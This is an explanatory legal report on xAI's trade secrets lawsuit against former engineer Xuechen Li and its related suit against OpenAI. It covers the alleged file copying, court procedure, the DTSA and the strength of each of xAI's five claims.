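# xAI v. Li: the trade secrets lawsuit against a former xAI engineer hired by OpenAI

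## The companies, the engineer and the law of trade secrets

*X.AI Corp. v. Li* is a trade secrets lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, filed in federal court in San Francisco on August 28, 2025. The defendant, Xuechen Li, is an engineer who had left xAI at the start of that month. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li copied confidential files to his own storage on July 25 and resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On September 24, xAI also sued OpenAI, in *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc.* In that suit, xAI claimed that OpenAI had recruited several xAI employees and directed or encouraged them to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025).

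Judge Rita F. Lin has presided over both cases. She dismissed the OpenAI case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a corrected complaint. She dismissed it again on June 15, 2026, this time without leave to amend. xAI filed a notice of appeal on July 13, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that hours later OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses. Both matters were still open in mid-July.

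Neither dismissal ended the claims against Li. In his case, Judge Lin issued an emergency order in September 2025 and scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting one for December 2, 2025. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets litigator who has been commenting on both suits, writes in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that federal prosecutors were investigating Li at the same time.

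### The parties

xAI makes Grok, a conversational model that writes text and code, works with images and speaks. The company entered the market in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The plaintiffs are two Nevada companies, X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC, both with their main offices in Palo Alto, California. Musk folded xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026 and rebranded it as SpaceXAI in July, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

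OpenAI is a nonprofit with several companies under its name, two of which are its co-defendants. xAI says OpenAI has more than 80 percent of the chatbot market. In its answer to xAI's suit, OpenAI (2025) admitted only that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users. Musk helped found OpenAI, and since February 2024 he has sued it repeatedly in California and Texas, with claims ranging from breach of contract to antitrust. The Washington Examiner reported that the June 2026 dismissal was his second courtroom loss to OpenAI in less than a month (*Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*, 2026).

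Most public information about Li comes from xAI, which is suing him. The company describes him as an accomplished researcher who earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2024. He joined xAI on or about February 26 of that year as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and signed a confidentiality agreement promising to protect the company's information and return it when he left. His job was to help develop and train Grok. xAI says this gave him access to components across its entire technology stack, so he may have been able to copy nearly all of it.

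### Whether Li ever worked at OpenAI

Li appears never to have worked at OpenAI, though some early press coverage said he had. Konnath's (2025) headline was *Ex-XAI Engineer Who Joined OpenAI Must Hand Over Devices*, and *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (Reuters, 2025) called OpenAI his "new employer". According to OpenAI, it sent Li an offer on July 28, 2025, he accepted by August 1, and it revoked the offer before he joined. OpenAI also says that xAI concedes this in its complaint in the OpenAI case.

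A reporter working from xAI's complaint could reasonably have made the mistake of thinking that Li already worked at OpenAI, because the complaint gave his start date as August 19, nine days before xAI sued him. OpenAI's answer does not give a date for the revocation. Tishler places it after the restraining order of September 2, and she too writes that Li never started. But in an earlier post she summarized xAI's amended complaint of October 2025 as alleging that OpenAI learned of the copying during Li's "onboarding", which is hard to reconcile with his never having started.

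The companies also disagree on a smaller point, when Li accepted the offer. xAI says he accepted before he resigned on July 28, the day OpenAI says it sent the offer. Both can be right only if he accepted at once or had agreed informally beforehand. Whether Li became an OpenAI employee matters legally because one way of holding a company liable for a theft requires that the thief work for it.

### What the law protects

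Both suits rest on the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 federal law that lets the owner of a trade secret sue over its misappropriation. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

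Suppose a paint company has a formula for a coating that dries in ten minutes, while its rivals' coatings take an hour. It keeps the formula in a restricted folder, shows it to four chemists and has each of them sign a confidentiality agreement. The formula is a trade secret, but it would stop being one if the company printed it on the can. The fact that paint dries faster in warm air is common knowledge, so it isn't a trade secret even if the company marks it "confidential".

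xAI claims trade secret protection for nearly all of its developments, among them model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), training data, tuning methods and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). That is a broad claim. Tishler cautions that some information about an advanced AI system falls outside trade secret law even when its owner keeps it confidential. Li's confidentiality agreement reached further than the statute, since it covered any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. An engineer could therefore break the contract by keeping a file that no court would call a trade secret.

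Under the DTSA, misappropriation includes acquiring someone else's trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. It also includes disclosing or using the secret without consent after getting it improperly. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to keep the secret.

### Taking, holding and using

Suppose one of the paint company's chemists sends the formula to her private email account the week before she leaves for a rival. She has broken her duty of secrecy to get a copy for herself, and on xAI's reading of the DTSA that is misappropriation even if she never opens the file. Reading the formula out to her new colleagues would be disclosure, and mixing a batch from it would be use. These acts happen on different days, leave different evidence and may be committed by different people.

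Courts applying California law do not treat merely possessing a trade secret as misappropriation, a rule that Tishler traces to *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp.*, a 2010 state appeals decision. The chemist faces liability because of how she got her copy. A colleague who learned the formula honestly at work and left with it only in his head has not misappropriated it unless he discloses or uses it.

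The rival that hires the chemist starts from a better position still. It did not send the email, and it may know nothing about it. There are several ways in which it could nonetheless become liable:

- Its managers accept the formula, knowing or having reason to know where it came from. The company has then acquired the secret itself.
- Its recruiter tells her to bring the formula along. Lawyers call this inducement.
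- She uses the formula at the rival's laboratory as part of her job. The rival may then be answerable under vicarious liability, an employer's responsibility for what its employees do in the course of their work.

If the file stays on her drive at home and nobody at the rival asked for it, the old employer has a claim against her but not against the rival. Some states would let the old employer argue that her new job is so similar that she will eventually have to use the formula, a theory called inevitable disclosure. California's courts reject this theory. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), an appeals court reasoned that it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a ban on working for competitors, which California has a strong public policy against.

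The rule protects people who change jobs but is hard on trade secret owners, who can seldom see inside a rival's laboratory. Judges accept indirect proof, though. Tishler points to *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*, a 2019 case in the same federal district, in which a competitor demonstrated advanced self-driving only ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. An expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time, and the court found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a lawsuit is pending. A suspicious jump is harder to spot in AI because companies release new capabilities so often, and even a model's builders may be unable to trace an ability to a particular piece of code.

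xAI's trade secret claim against Li can therefore rest on the copying, while its separate suit against OpenAI had to rest on something that OpenAI did, or that an employee did while working there.

### How a federal civil case proceeds

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's version of events before any judge has tested it. The plaintiff's lawyers are supposed to investigate the facts before filing. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Lin held xAI to that duty in March 2026, when she refused to pause the case for six months so that xAI could investigate claims she had already dismissed.

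The defendant may reply with an answer, which admits, denies or pleads ignorance of each allegation in turn. OpenAI's answer mostly denies the allegations or pleads ignorance of them, so the few facts it admits, such as having made Li an offer and revoked it, are better established than most of the story. By contrast, the complaint gives only xAI's account of Li's reported confession. xAI says he admitted the taking in August 2025, in person and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

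A plaintiff who fears harm before the case is decided may ask for a temporary restraining order (TRO), an emergency order that briefly keeps matters as they are until a fuller hearing on a preliminary injunction. The judge weighs the evidence available so far rather than taking the complaint as true. She considers, among other things, whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair. Her conclusion is a prediction based on limited evidence, and it may change later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI's request in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Judge Lin found that the evidence met the requirements for a TRO, but she did not rule that Li was liable.

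On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that every fact alleged in the complaint is true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, and asks whether the result adds up to a valid claim. The judge does not have to accept speculation or bare legal conclusions. Some judges share a provisional view before they hear argument, as Judge Lin did in the OpenAI case in February 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Judge signals skepticism toward xAI trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026). Because both of her dismissals came at this stage, she assumed that Li had taken xAI's files and did not decide whether he actually had.

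If a complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and have its witnesses answer questions under oath. The judge settles disputes about what a party may demand, without presuming that either side is right. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge reads the evidence in favor of the side opposing the request and considers whether a reasonable jury could find for that side. At trial, neither side gets a favorable assumption, and the plaintiff must persuade the jury that its version is more likely true than not. xAI requested a jury trial in the Li case.

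The sequence of these stages can vary. In the Li case, Judge Lin authorized expedited discovery in the restraining order, five days after xAI filed its complaint.

### Timeline of the two cases

The events span a little under two and a half years, from Li's first day at xAI to the filings of July 13, 2026.

| Date | Case | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2024 | Both | Li starts at xAI and signs the confidentiality agreement | xAI |
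| July 25, 2025 | Both | Li copies xAI files to personal storage, xAI alleges | xAI |
| July 28, 2025 | Both | Li resigns; OpenAI sends him a job offer | xAI; OpenAI |
| August 1, 2025 | Both | On his last day Li certifies that he has returned xAI's material | xAI |
| August 11, 2025 | Li | xAI finds the copying in its security logs, by its account, and writes to Li | xAI |
| August 14–15, 2025 | Li | Li meets xAI with his lawyer and, xAI says, admits taking files | xAI |
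| August 18, 2025 | Li | Li agrees to let xAI's experts search his devices and accounts | xAI |
| August 27, 2025 | Li | FBI agents search Li's home, car and hotel room, according to his filings | Beck Reed Riden |
| August 28, 2025 | Li | xAI sues Li | xAI |
| September 2, 2025 | Li | Judge Lin issues the restraining order | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| September 9, 2025 | Li | Judge Lin lets Li invoke his right to silence question by question | Beck Reed Riden |
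| September 24, 2025 | OpenAI | xAI sues OpenAI | Bloomberg Law |
| October 2, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI files its answer and a motion to dismiss | Beck Reed Riden |
| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI | The court confirms that xAI's amended complaint has made that motion moot | Beck Reed Riden |
| December 2, 2025 | Li | Scheduled date of the preliminary injunction hearing | Beck Reed Riden |
| February 3, 2026 | OpenAI | Judge Lin hears argument on dismissal | Daily Journal |
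| February 24, 2026 | OpenAI | First dismissal, with leave to amend by March 17 | Beck Reed Riden |
| March 9, 2026 | OpenAI | Judge Lin refuses xAI a six-month pause | Bloomberg Law |
| June 15, 2026 | OpenAI | Second dismissal, without leave to amend | Stanciuc |
| July 13, 2026 | OpenAI | xAI gives notice of appeal; OpenAI requests more than $1 million in legal expenses | Stanciuc |

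## What xAI says Xuechen Li did in July and August 2025

The fullest account of what Li did that summer is the complaint xAI filed on August 28. *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Li has denied wrongdoing, but does not specify what he denies.

### The share sales and the alleged copying

xAI paid Li partly in stock options and shares. In June 2025 it arranged for a buyer to take some of his shares for more than $4.7 million, and the cash reached him on July 23. xAI says Li then persuaded it to arrange another sale, for $2.2 million, and that it agreed because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. That money arrived on July 25, bringing the total to about $7 million.

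On the same day, a Friday, Li allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. xAI calls this storage his "Personal System" and defines it loosely enough to cover a flash drive, a home computer or a cloud account. Further on, xAI mentions a "critical account" to which he uploaded the files, so at least part of the storage was online, but it doesn't name the service.

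xAI is just as vague about the files. It calls them "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's, and gives no file names, number or volume. It says they could save a competitor billions of dollars in research and years of engineering, without showing how it arrived at that. A company has good reason to be vague in a public filing, because describing a secret in detail would give it away. Still, nobody can tell from the complaint how much Li took or what it was worth.

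xAI says Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. He also allegedly deleted his browser history and the laptop's system logs. People routinely compress files to make them smaller and faster to transfer, and renaming them can be innocent too. Deleting system logs is harder to explain, since few users ever have a reason to touch them.

xAI describes the money and the copying together, suggesting that Li waited to be paid before he took the files. The dates fit that account, but they would also fit an engineer who planned to leave honestly and wanted to sell his shares first.

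### The resignation and the termination certificate

Li resigned on Monday, July 28, the next working day. xAI says he had already accepted OpenAI's offer, with a start date of August 19, but elsewhere in the complaint it says that on August 1 he was still "engaged in discussions" to join OpenAI.

Li signed the termination certificate on August 1, his last day. In it, he stated that he had complied with his confidentiality agreement, had searched diligently for xAI's documents and had returned all of them. The documents listed in the certificate included notes, drawings, code, software and databases.

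He also promised not to use or disclose xAI's confidential information. He agreed that if he had used a personal computer, server or email account for it, he would give xAI a usable copy before permanently deleting his own, and let the company check that he had done so.

xAI says Li knew these statements were false when he signed the certificate, because the files had been in his personal storage for a week. The company bases its fraud claim on its allegation that it trusted the certificate and so let him leave without investigating him.

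### Discovery and the alleged admission

xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from security software meant to detect and prevent the removal of data. That was 17 days after the alleged upload. xAI doesn't explain why the software failed to block it, or why nobody noticed sooner. Nor does it explain how the record survived Li's alleged deletion of system logs. The likely answer is that the security software kept its own records, out of his reach.

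xAI emailed Li a demand letter that day. It told him to return and delete the data, and asked for a written description of what he had taken, a copy of anything he still had and access to his storage. It also asked whether he had used the information or disclosed it to anyone. xAI complains that he hired a criminal defense lawyer instead of answering at once. That says little about guilt, since the letter accused him of something that could be a federal crime.

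Li and his lawyer met xAI on Thursday, August 14, and again on Friday, at the Redwood City office of xAI's law firm, Winston & Strawn. xAI says Li admitted there that he had intentionally taken its files and had covered his tracks by deleting logs and renaming and compressing the files. According to xAI, he also said he understood how serious this was and gave the company a handwritten statement containing the same admissions.

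The complaint describes this confession in two ways. In the account of the meetings, Li admits to taking files. In an earlier summary, he admits that he "misappropriated" confidential information and trade secrets, and xAI calls the facts "beyond dispute". Li could confess to taking a file, but a court would have to decide whether the file was a trade secret and whether taking it was misappropriation. xAI quotes none of Li's own words from the confession, although it quotes extensively from the documents he signed. It attached the confidentiality agreement and the termination certificate to the complaint as exhibits, but cites no exhibit for the handwritten statement.

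Some press reports describe admissions that xAI does not allege. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the lawsuit says Li admitted stealing the secrets "to bring with him" to OpenAI. xAI alleges no admission about his purpose. NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* (2025) says he documented his "negligence" in the handwritten statement. NTD gives no source for that word, which isn't in the complaint and would be odd in a confession to taking files on purpose.

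### The access authorization and the missing password

The two sides kept negotiating over the weekend. For part of that time, Li let xAI hold two of his personal laptops and his phone "as a showing of good faith", but he did not let xAI open them. By then he had an employment lawyer as well. On Monday, August 18, he signed the access authorization.

The document allowed an expert hired by xAI or its law firm to make forensic images of Li's devices and accounts. These are complete copies, which can include traces of activity that an ordinary copy would miss. xAI could search the images for its own information and for evidence that Li had opened or sent it, and could delete any confidential information it found. The search could also cover his messages and notes about xAI's competitors, artificial intelligence or his field in general.

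Li said he was supplying all the passwords and security codes needed. He agreed not to change them until September 15, or until the copying was finished if that took longer. xAI says it put off suing him because of this agreement.

xAI then found that Li had not supplied the password for the critical account, which it says he had changed on August 11, after he received the demand letter. While examining his devices, xAI also found several accounts that he had not disclosed. It says he had uploaded its material to some of them, and that this material "potentially" included confidential information. When xAI raised the matter, Li's counsel replied that he did not "remember" the password or the other accounts. xAI did not believe this, because he had changed the password only a week before signing and had used the accounts recently.

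Li changed the password a week before he signed the authorization, so the change itself did not breach it. He may have wanted to lock xAI out, or he may have been securing an account after a hostile letter from the company. Failing to supply the new password is more damaging, because the authorization was meant to give xAI access. His counsel's explanation that he forgot the password could be true, since people do forget them, especially ones that a browser saves. xAI sued Li ten days after he signed.

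### What supports each allegation

In its complaint, xAI bases some allegations on computer records or signed documents, and others on what Li allegedly admitted or what xAI infers from his behavior. The table sorts the main allegations by the support xAI gives for them.

| Allegation | Support | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Li copied files on July 25 | Security logs; alleged admission | xAI describes the logs but quotes no entries |
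| He renamed and compressed files and deleted logs | Alleged admission, spoken and handwritten | xAI cites no separate evidence of these steps |
| He certified that he had returned xAI's material | Signed document | The signature doesn't prove what he still had |
| He knew the certificate was false | Inference from the copying and the alleged admission | He must have known on August 1 that he still had the files |
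| He changed a password on August 11 | xAI's statement | xAI doesn't explain how it knows |
| He left accounts out of the authorization | Examination of his devices | xAI is unsure whether the accounts held confidential information |
| He intended to use or disclose the files | Inference from the timing, the concealment and the OpenAI job | xAI reports no admission of this |

The copying is the best supported of the serious allegations, because xAI has logs as well as Li's alleged handwritten confession. The allegation that he concealed the copying depends much more on the confession, which his lawyers could try to exclude at trial. Federal evidence rules restrict the use of statements people make while trying to settle a dispute, and xAI itself calls the August meetings "negotiations". Without the confession, xAI would still have its logs, but it would need other evidence of concealment.

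xAI's claim about what Li meant to do with the files has the weakest support. Taking a new job and copying files in the same week looks suspicious, and hiding the copying looks worse. But people sometimes keep old work for reference or out of vanity, and might hide it if they knew their contract forbade it. If Li did this, he would still have broken his confidentiality agreement, but he would not have been planning to help OpenAI.

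### No allegation that the files reached OpenAI

In the August complaint, xAI accuses Li of keeping the files with the intention of using, disclosing or publishing them, but does not allege that he gave any of them to OpenAI or anyone else. It describes what a competitor "could" do with the files and says it is still investigating how much he took. It also accuses him of having "made use of" its data, but the acts it lists there are the upload, the false certificate and the refusal to return the files. xAI had asked Li in the demand letter whether he had disclosed anything. It doesn't report an answer, and none of the admissions it describes concerns disclosure.

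xAI did not fill this gap when it sued OpenAI on September 24. By then it alleged that Li had moved source code from a personal cloud account to his own laptop, according to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025). It did not allege that he had sent the code to OpenAI.

xAI did add an allegation that Li had shared confidential information in an interview presentation to OpenAI on July 13. It made this claim "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they suspect something but lack direct knowledge of it. OpenAI denies that the presentation took place. Even if it did, it came 12 days before the alleged copying, so it can't show what happened to the files Li took on July 25.

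In its answer to the suit, OpenAI says that Li did not transfer the source code to it or tell it he had downloaded any. When xAI sued Li, it had not managed to open the critical account, so it could not establish whether he had passed the files on.

### Where the "entire code base" came from

xAI's August complaint does not mention source code as something Li took, although press accounts often describe him as accused of taking the company's entire code base. Code comes up mainly in passages the complaint quotes from Li's contract and termination certificate, which list the many kinds of material those documents cover. The closest the complaint comes to the press description is a statement that Li had access to components across xAI's whole technology stack, which is not a claim that he took them.

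The earliest dated appearance of the phrase is in NTD's September 1 article, which quotes a post by Musk on X: "He accepted an offer at OpenAI and then uploaded our entire codebase!" Within two days, Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) used the phrase in quotation marks without giving a source. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Breaks Ground in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025) attributed it to xAI on September 16.

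Musk wrote "codebase" as one word and Bloomberg Law quoted it as two, so its reporters may have taken it from another source, possibly the papers xAI filed when it requested the restraining order. NTD cites "court documents" for a statement that Li had access to the entire Grok codebase, which isn't in the complaint either. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not adopt the description in the restraining order, which refers only to "the xAI files uploaded to his Personal System".

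According to Tishler's summary for Beck Reed Riden, xAI accused Li in September of taking source code, and in October it alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts. GitHub is a service programmers use to store and share code. xAI may have learned more from Li's devices between the two accusations. The October claim is still an allegation, and xAI made it in its amended complaint against OpenAI, which is a separate lawsuit from the one against Li.

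Musk's post also changed the order of events. He said Li accepted the job and then uploaded the code, which makes the upload look like preparation for working at OpenAI. In the August complaint, xAI says only that Li accepted before he resigned on July 28, which could have been before or after he copied the files on July 25. If OpenAI sent its offer on July 28, as it says, Li copied the files before he had a written offer, although OpenAI was already recruiting him.

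### Li's response

Li has said very little in public. He did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Bloomberg Government the day after xAI sued him, and his lawyer did not immediately respond to Reuters when Judge Lin issued the restraining order. His only specific reply on the facts, given through his counsel, is that he did not remember the password or the other accounts. That reply is public because xAI repeated it to dispute it.

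Bloomberg Law reported that at the September 2 hearing, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. This did not concede that xAI's account was true, since a lawyer may accept a temporary order that the judge is plainly going to grant and dispute the facts later. Two weeks after the hearing, Bloomberg Law noted that Li had not yet responded to the allegations in court filings.

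Tishler, writing for Beck Reed Riden, describes filings in which Li invoked his Fifth Amendment privilege in response to many of xAI's questions. His lawyers argued that obeying the order would in effect make him admit that he had possessed and moved stolen data. They were describing how prosecutors could use his answers, so the argument is neither a confession nor a denial.

Stempel reported in June 2026 that Li had denied wrongdoing, but did not say when or cite a document. The denial could be compatible with the handwritten statement, though the two seem to conflict. Li might accept that he took files but deny that they were trade secrets, or that he ever meant to give them to anyone. He might also dispute xAI's description of what he wrote.

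Li's conduct in August is also ambiguous. Within a week of the demand letter, he had met xAI twice, handed over three devices and agreed to a broad search of his accounts. xAI calls this a continuing deception because of the missing password and the undisclosed accounts. Without those omissions, his conduct would look like cooperation. By the time xAI sued, federal agents had searched his home, so he had good reason to stay silent whether or not xAI's account was accurate.

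## The five claims in the complaint and what each must prove

xAI turned its account of that summer into five legal claims against Li. Under four of them xAI lists the same three acts: he uploaded its data to his own storage, falsely certified that he had deleted his copies, and refused to give the data back. The fraud claim concerns the certificate alone.

Only the DTSA claim arises under federal law, and xAI relies on it to be in federal court. xAI asks Judge Lin to hear the four California claims as well because they concern the same events. If the DTSA claim failed early, she could decline to keep the others, and xAI would have to take them to state court.

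| Claim | What xAI must prove | Must the files be trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the confidentiality agreement | A valid contract, xAI's own performance, a breach by Li and resulting harm | No, other confidential information is enough |
| Breach of the termination certificate | The same | No, the certificate covers all xAI documents |
| Misappropriation under the DTSA | xAI had a trade secret, Li misappropriated it, and this caused or threatened damage | Yes |
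| Violation of California Penal Code section 502 | Li knowingly accessed a computer, took or copied data without permission, and caused damage or loss | No, any data will do |
| Fraud in the termination certificate | A false statement, knowledge that it was false, intent that xAI rely on it, reasonable reliance and resulting harm | No |

### The two contract claims

To support its claim under the confidentiality agreement, xAI has the contract Li signed. It says it met its own obligations by paying him and giving him the access his job required, and that he breached the agreement by uploading the files and not returning them when he left. If xAI can prove the upload, it will have proved most of this claim.

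xAI could win its contract claim even if no file turned out to be a trade secret. Suppose Li copied an internal memo explaining a training technique that other companies had already published. The memo would probably fail the DTSA's test because the technique is common knowledge. But the termination certificate covers all xAI documents, and in it Li promised to hand over any xAI information on his personal systems, "including but not limited to" confidential information. Keeping the memo would break that promise. If the memo also contained non-public details that a competitor could use against xAI, keeping it would break the confidentiality agreement too.

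Li's lawyers could argue that the confidentiality agreement is too broad to enforce. California voids contracts that stop people from practicing their trade, and in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020) a state appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they kept a former employee out of his field. That defense is weaker against a claim over files than it would be against one over what Li remembered, because having to return files doesn't keep anyone from working.

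Li would do better to contest the harm. xAI alleges lost business, a lost competitive advantage and damage to its reputation, but gives no example of any of them. California courts can award a token sum for a breach that caused no provable loss, and they don't award punitive damages for breach of contract. The contract claims are therefore the easiest for xAI to win and could be worth the least.

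The claim over the termination certificate has two further problems. Li signed it on August 1, so the July 25 upload that xAI lists as a breach can't have breached it. xAI also says it hired and paid Li in exchange for signing the certificate, but it had hired him 17 months earlier. A contract normally requires each side to give something in return, and Li could argue that xAI gave him nothing new on his last day. xAI can answer that he had agreed in 2024 to sign such a statement when he left. If that answer fails, xAI loses little, because the confidentiality agreement already required him to return confidential material.

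### The access authorization

The complaint's cover page also lists a claim for breach of the access authorization, but none of the five claims in the body is about that document. xAI describes the missing password and the undisclosed accounts, and says that Li entered into the authorization "fraudulently", but its fraud claim covers only the termination certificate. xAI also asks the judge to forbid further violations of the other two documents, but not of the authorization.

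The omission is odd because the authorization would, in one respect, make a better contract claim than the certificate. xAI says it delayed suing because it relied on Li's signature, and a company can offer such a delay in return for a promise. The lawyers may have dropped the claim on purpose or left it out by mistake while drafting in a hurry. xAI could ask to add it later, since the facts are already in the complaint.

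### Misappropriation under the DTSA

Under the *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (DTSA), a plaintiff must prove that it had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened damage (*Inteliclear, LLC v. Etc Global Holdings*, 2020). That ruling came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Lin. The Act also requires the secret to be linked to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. To show this link, xAI points out that customers across the country use Grok over the internet.

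xAI has plenty to say about how it guards its information. It describes background checks, security training, encrypted disks, a team dedicated to security and a confidentiality agreement with every employee. Gould treated confidentiality terms as a reasonable step toward secrecy, so this part of the claim looks sound. Li could point out that the security software let the upload through and that nobody noticed for 17 days, but the DTSA requires reasonable measures, which can fail.

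Li's best argument against the misappropriation claim is that he acquired the files lawfully, as an employee with access to them, and that merely keeping them isn't misappropriation. xAI would reply that copying them to his personal storage was a new acquisition, in breach of his duty of secrecy. That is the more natural reading of such a late upload. The claim would then rest on the upload alone, because certifying falsely and refusing to return files are not ways of acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and are mainly evidence of his intent.

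xAI doesn't have to show that a competitor ever saw the files, since threatened damage is enough. It does have to say what the secrets are, and here the complaint is at its weakest.

### How precisely, and when, xAI must identify its secrets

xAI's description of the files as AI technologies with better features than ChatGPT's praises Grok without picking out any piece of information. Features are also a poor candidate for secrecy, because customers can see them. Gould noted in *InteliClear* that something any user sees at a glance is hard to call a trade secret.

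InteliClear made software for processing securities trades and accused a former customer of copying it. At first it described its secrets about as loosely as xAI does, listing the "unique design and concepts" of its system along with the software, formulas, processes and tools. Gould wrote that plaintiffs may not rely on "catchall" phrases or merely name categories. They must separate their secrets from what people in the field already know, so that the defendant can prepare a rebuttal and the jury can tell what it is judging.

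InteliClear's claim survived because its general manager then filed a sealed statement identifying particular tables, columns, account identifiers and methods in its database. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find this precise enough, and that one well-identified secret would let the case continue. A long description isn't enough by itself. Gould contrasted the statement with a 2002 case in which another appeals court rejected 43 pages of description because the plaintiff had described its whole software package and left the judge to find the secrets in it.

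xAI's description would fail that test today. But the test comes late in a lawsuit, as the Ninth Circuit explained on August 12, 2025, sixteen days before xAI sued. The dispute was between two DNA-sequencing companies. The trial judge had ordered the plaintiff, Quintara, to spell out its secrets at the start of discovery. He found nine of its eleven descriptions inadequate and struck them from the case. Quintara went to trial on one of the remaining two and lost.

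In *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc* (2025), Judge Anthony Johnstone held that the trial judge had ruled too soon on whether the plaintiff had described its trade secrets precisely enough. The early deadline came from the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA), which requires a plaintiff to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before discovery about them begins. The DTSA has no such rule. Whether a description is precise enough is a question of fact, usually decided at summary judgment or trial, and the parties can refine the description as they exchange documents.

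*Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020), from the law firm WilmerHale, told clients that *InteliClear* required plaintiffs to identify their trade secrets before discovery even under the federal act. Five years later, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Quintara* ruled out that reading. Cooley's *Impact of Ninth Circuit’s Recent Decision in Federal Trade Secret Cases* (2025) called the new ruling a win for plaintiffs, and Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision Concerning Identification of Trade Secrets* (2025) stressed that California's rule does not govern claims brought "solely under the DTSA".

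xAI brought exactly that kind of claim and left CUTSA out. Whether or not *Quintara* prompted the choice, it let xAI seek Li's devices before listing its secrets. It also kept xAI clear of a question that the Ninth Circuit avoided, according to White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California*: whether the early deadline binds federal courts when a plaintiff does sue under CUTSA.

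Li can still press xAI to specify its trade secrets. *Quintara* concerned discovery, so he could argue on a motion to dismiss that the complaint is too vague to answer. Judges also keep broad power over how and when the parties disclose trade secrets. Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025) said this could benefit defendants. Johnstone suggested limiting discovery at first to the identity of the secrets. If a plaintiff still refused to be specific, the judge could exclude any details it produced later.

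Because Li allegedly has the files already, xAI can less easily rely on the usual excuse for vagueness, that a precise description would reveal the secret. xAI could keep the details from everyone else by filing its list of trade secrets under seal, as InteliClear did.

Beck Reed Riden reports that by October 2025 xAI had named Grok's full source code and architecture in its suit against OpenAI, including its training methods and its tokenization, the way it splits text into pieces a model can process. This is much clearer than "cutting-edge AI technologies". But if xAI claimed everything in the code as a single secret, it would invite the objection that defeated the 43 pages. Any large body of software contains routine material, and xAI would eventually have to identify the parts that only it knows.

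### Section 502 of the Penal Code

California Penal Code *Section 502* (2024) makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and, without permission, take, copy or use data from it. An owner of the data who suffers damage or loss can also sue. "Data" includes information, facts and software in any form, so xAI needn't show that the files were secret or valuable.

In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that section 502 requires only knowing access, and that taking the data without permission makes that access unlawful. This rules out much of the defense that an engineer had permission because he copied from his own work laptop. xAI says it gave Li access only so that he could do his job.

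The statute also exempts acts within the scope of employment, meaning those "reasonably necessary" to a work assignment. Li would need to name an assignment that called for copying the files to his private storage three days before he resigned. If he did rename the files and delete the logs, a jury would probably not believe him.

Li has a stronger argument on loss, which xAI alleges in one sentence without a figure. The statute lets an owner recover what it reasonably spent checking whether the access altered, damaged or deleted its data. xAI's forensic work was largely a search for where copies had gone, and Li could argue that the statute doesn't cover that expense. xAI could answer that he had deleted system logs, so it had to check what else was missing.

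### Fraud in the termination certificate

Federal rules require a plaintiff to plead fraud in detail, and xAI does so by giving the date, the document and the words Li used. The clearest example is Li's statement that he had returned all of xAI's documents, which he must have known was untrue if he had uploaded the files a week earlier.

xAI also counts his promises as fraud, among them the promise to let it inspect his systems. Breaking a promise is ordinarily just a breach of contract. To make it fraud, xAI must prove that he never meant to keep it when he signed, and xAI infers this from his concealment of the storage.

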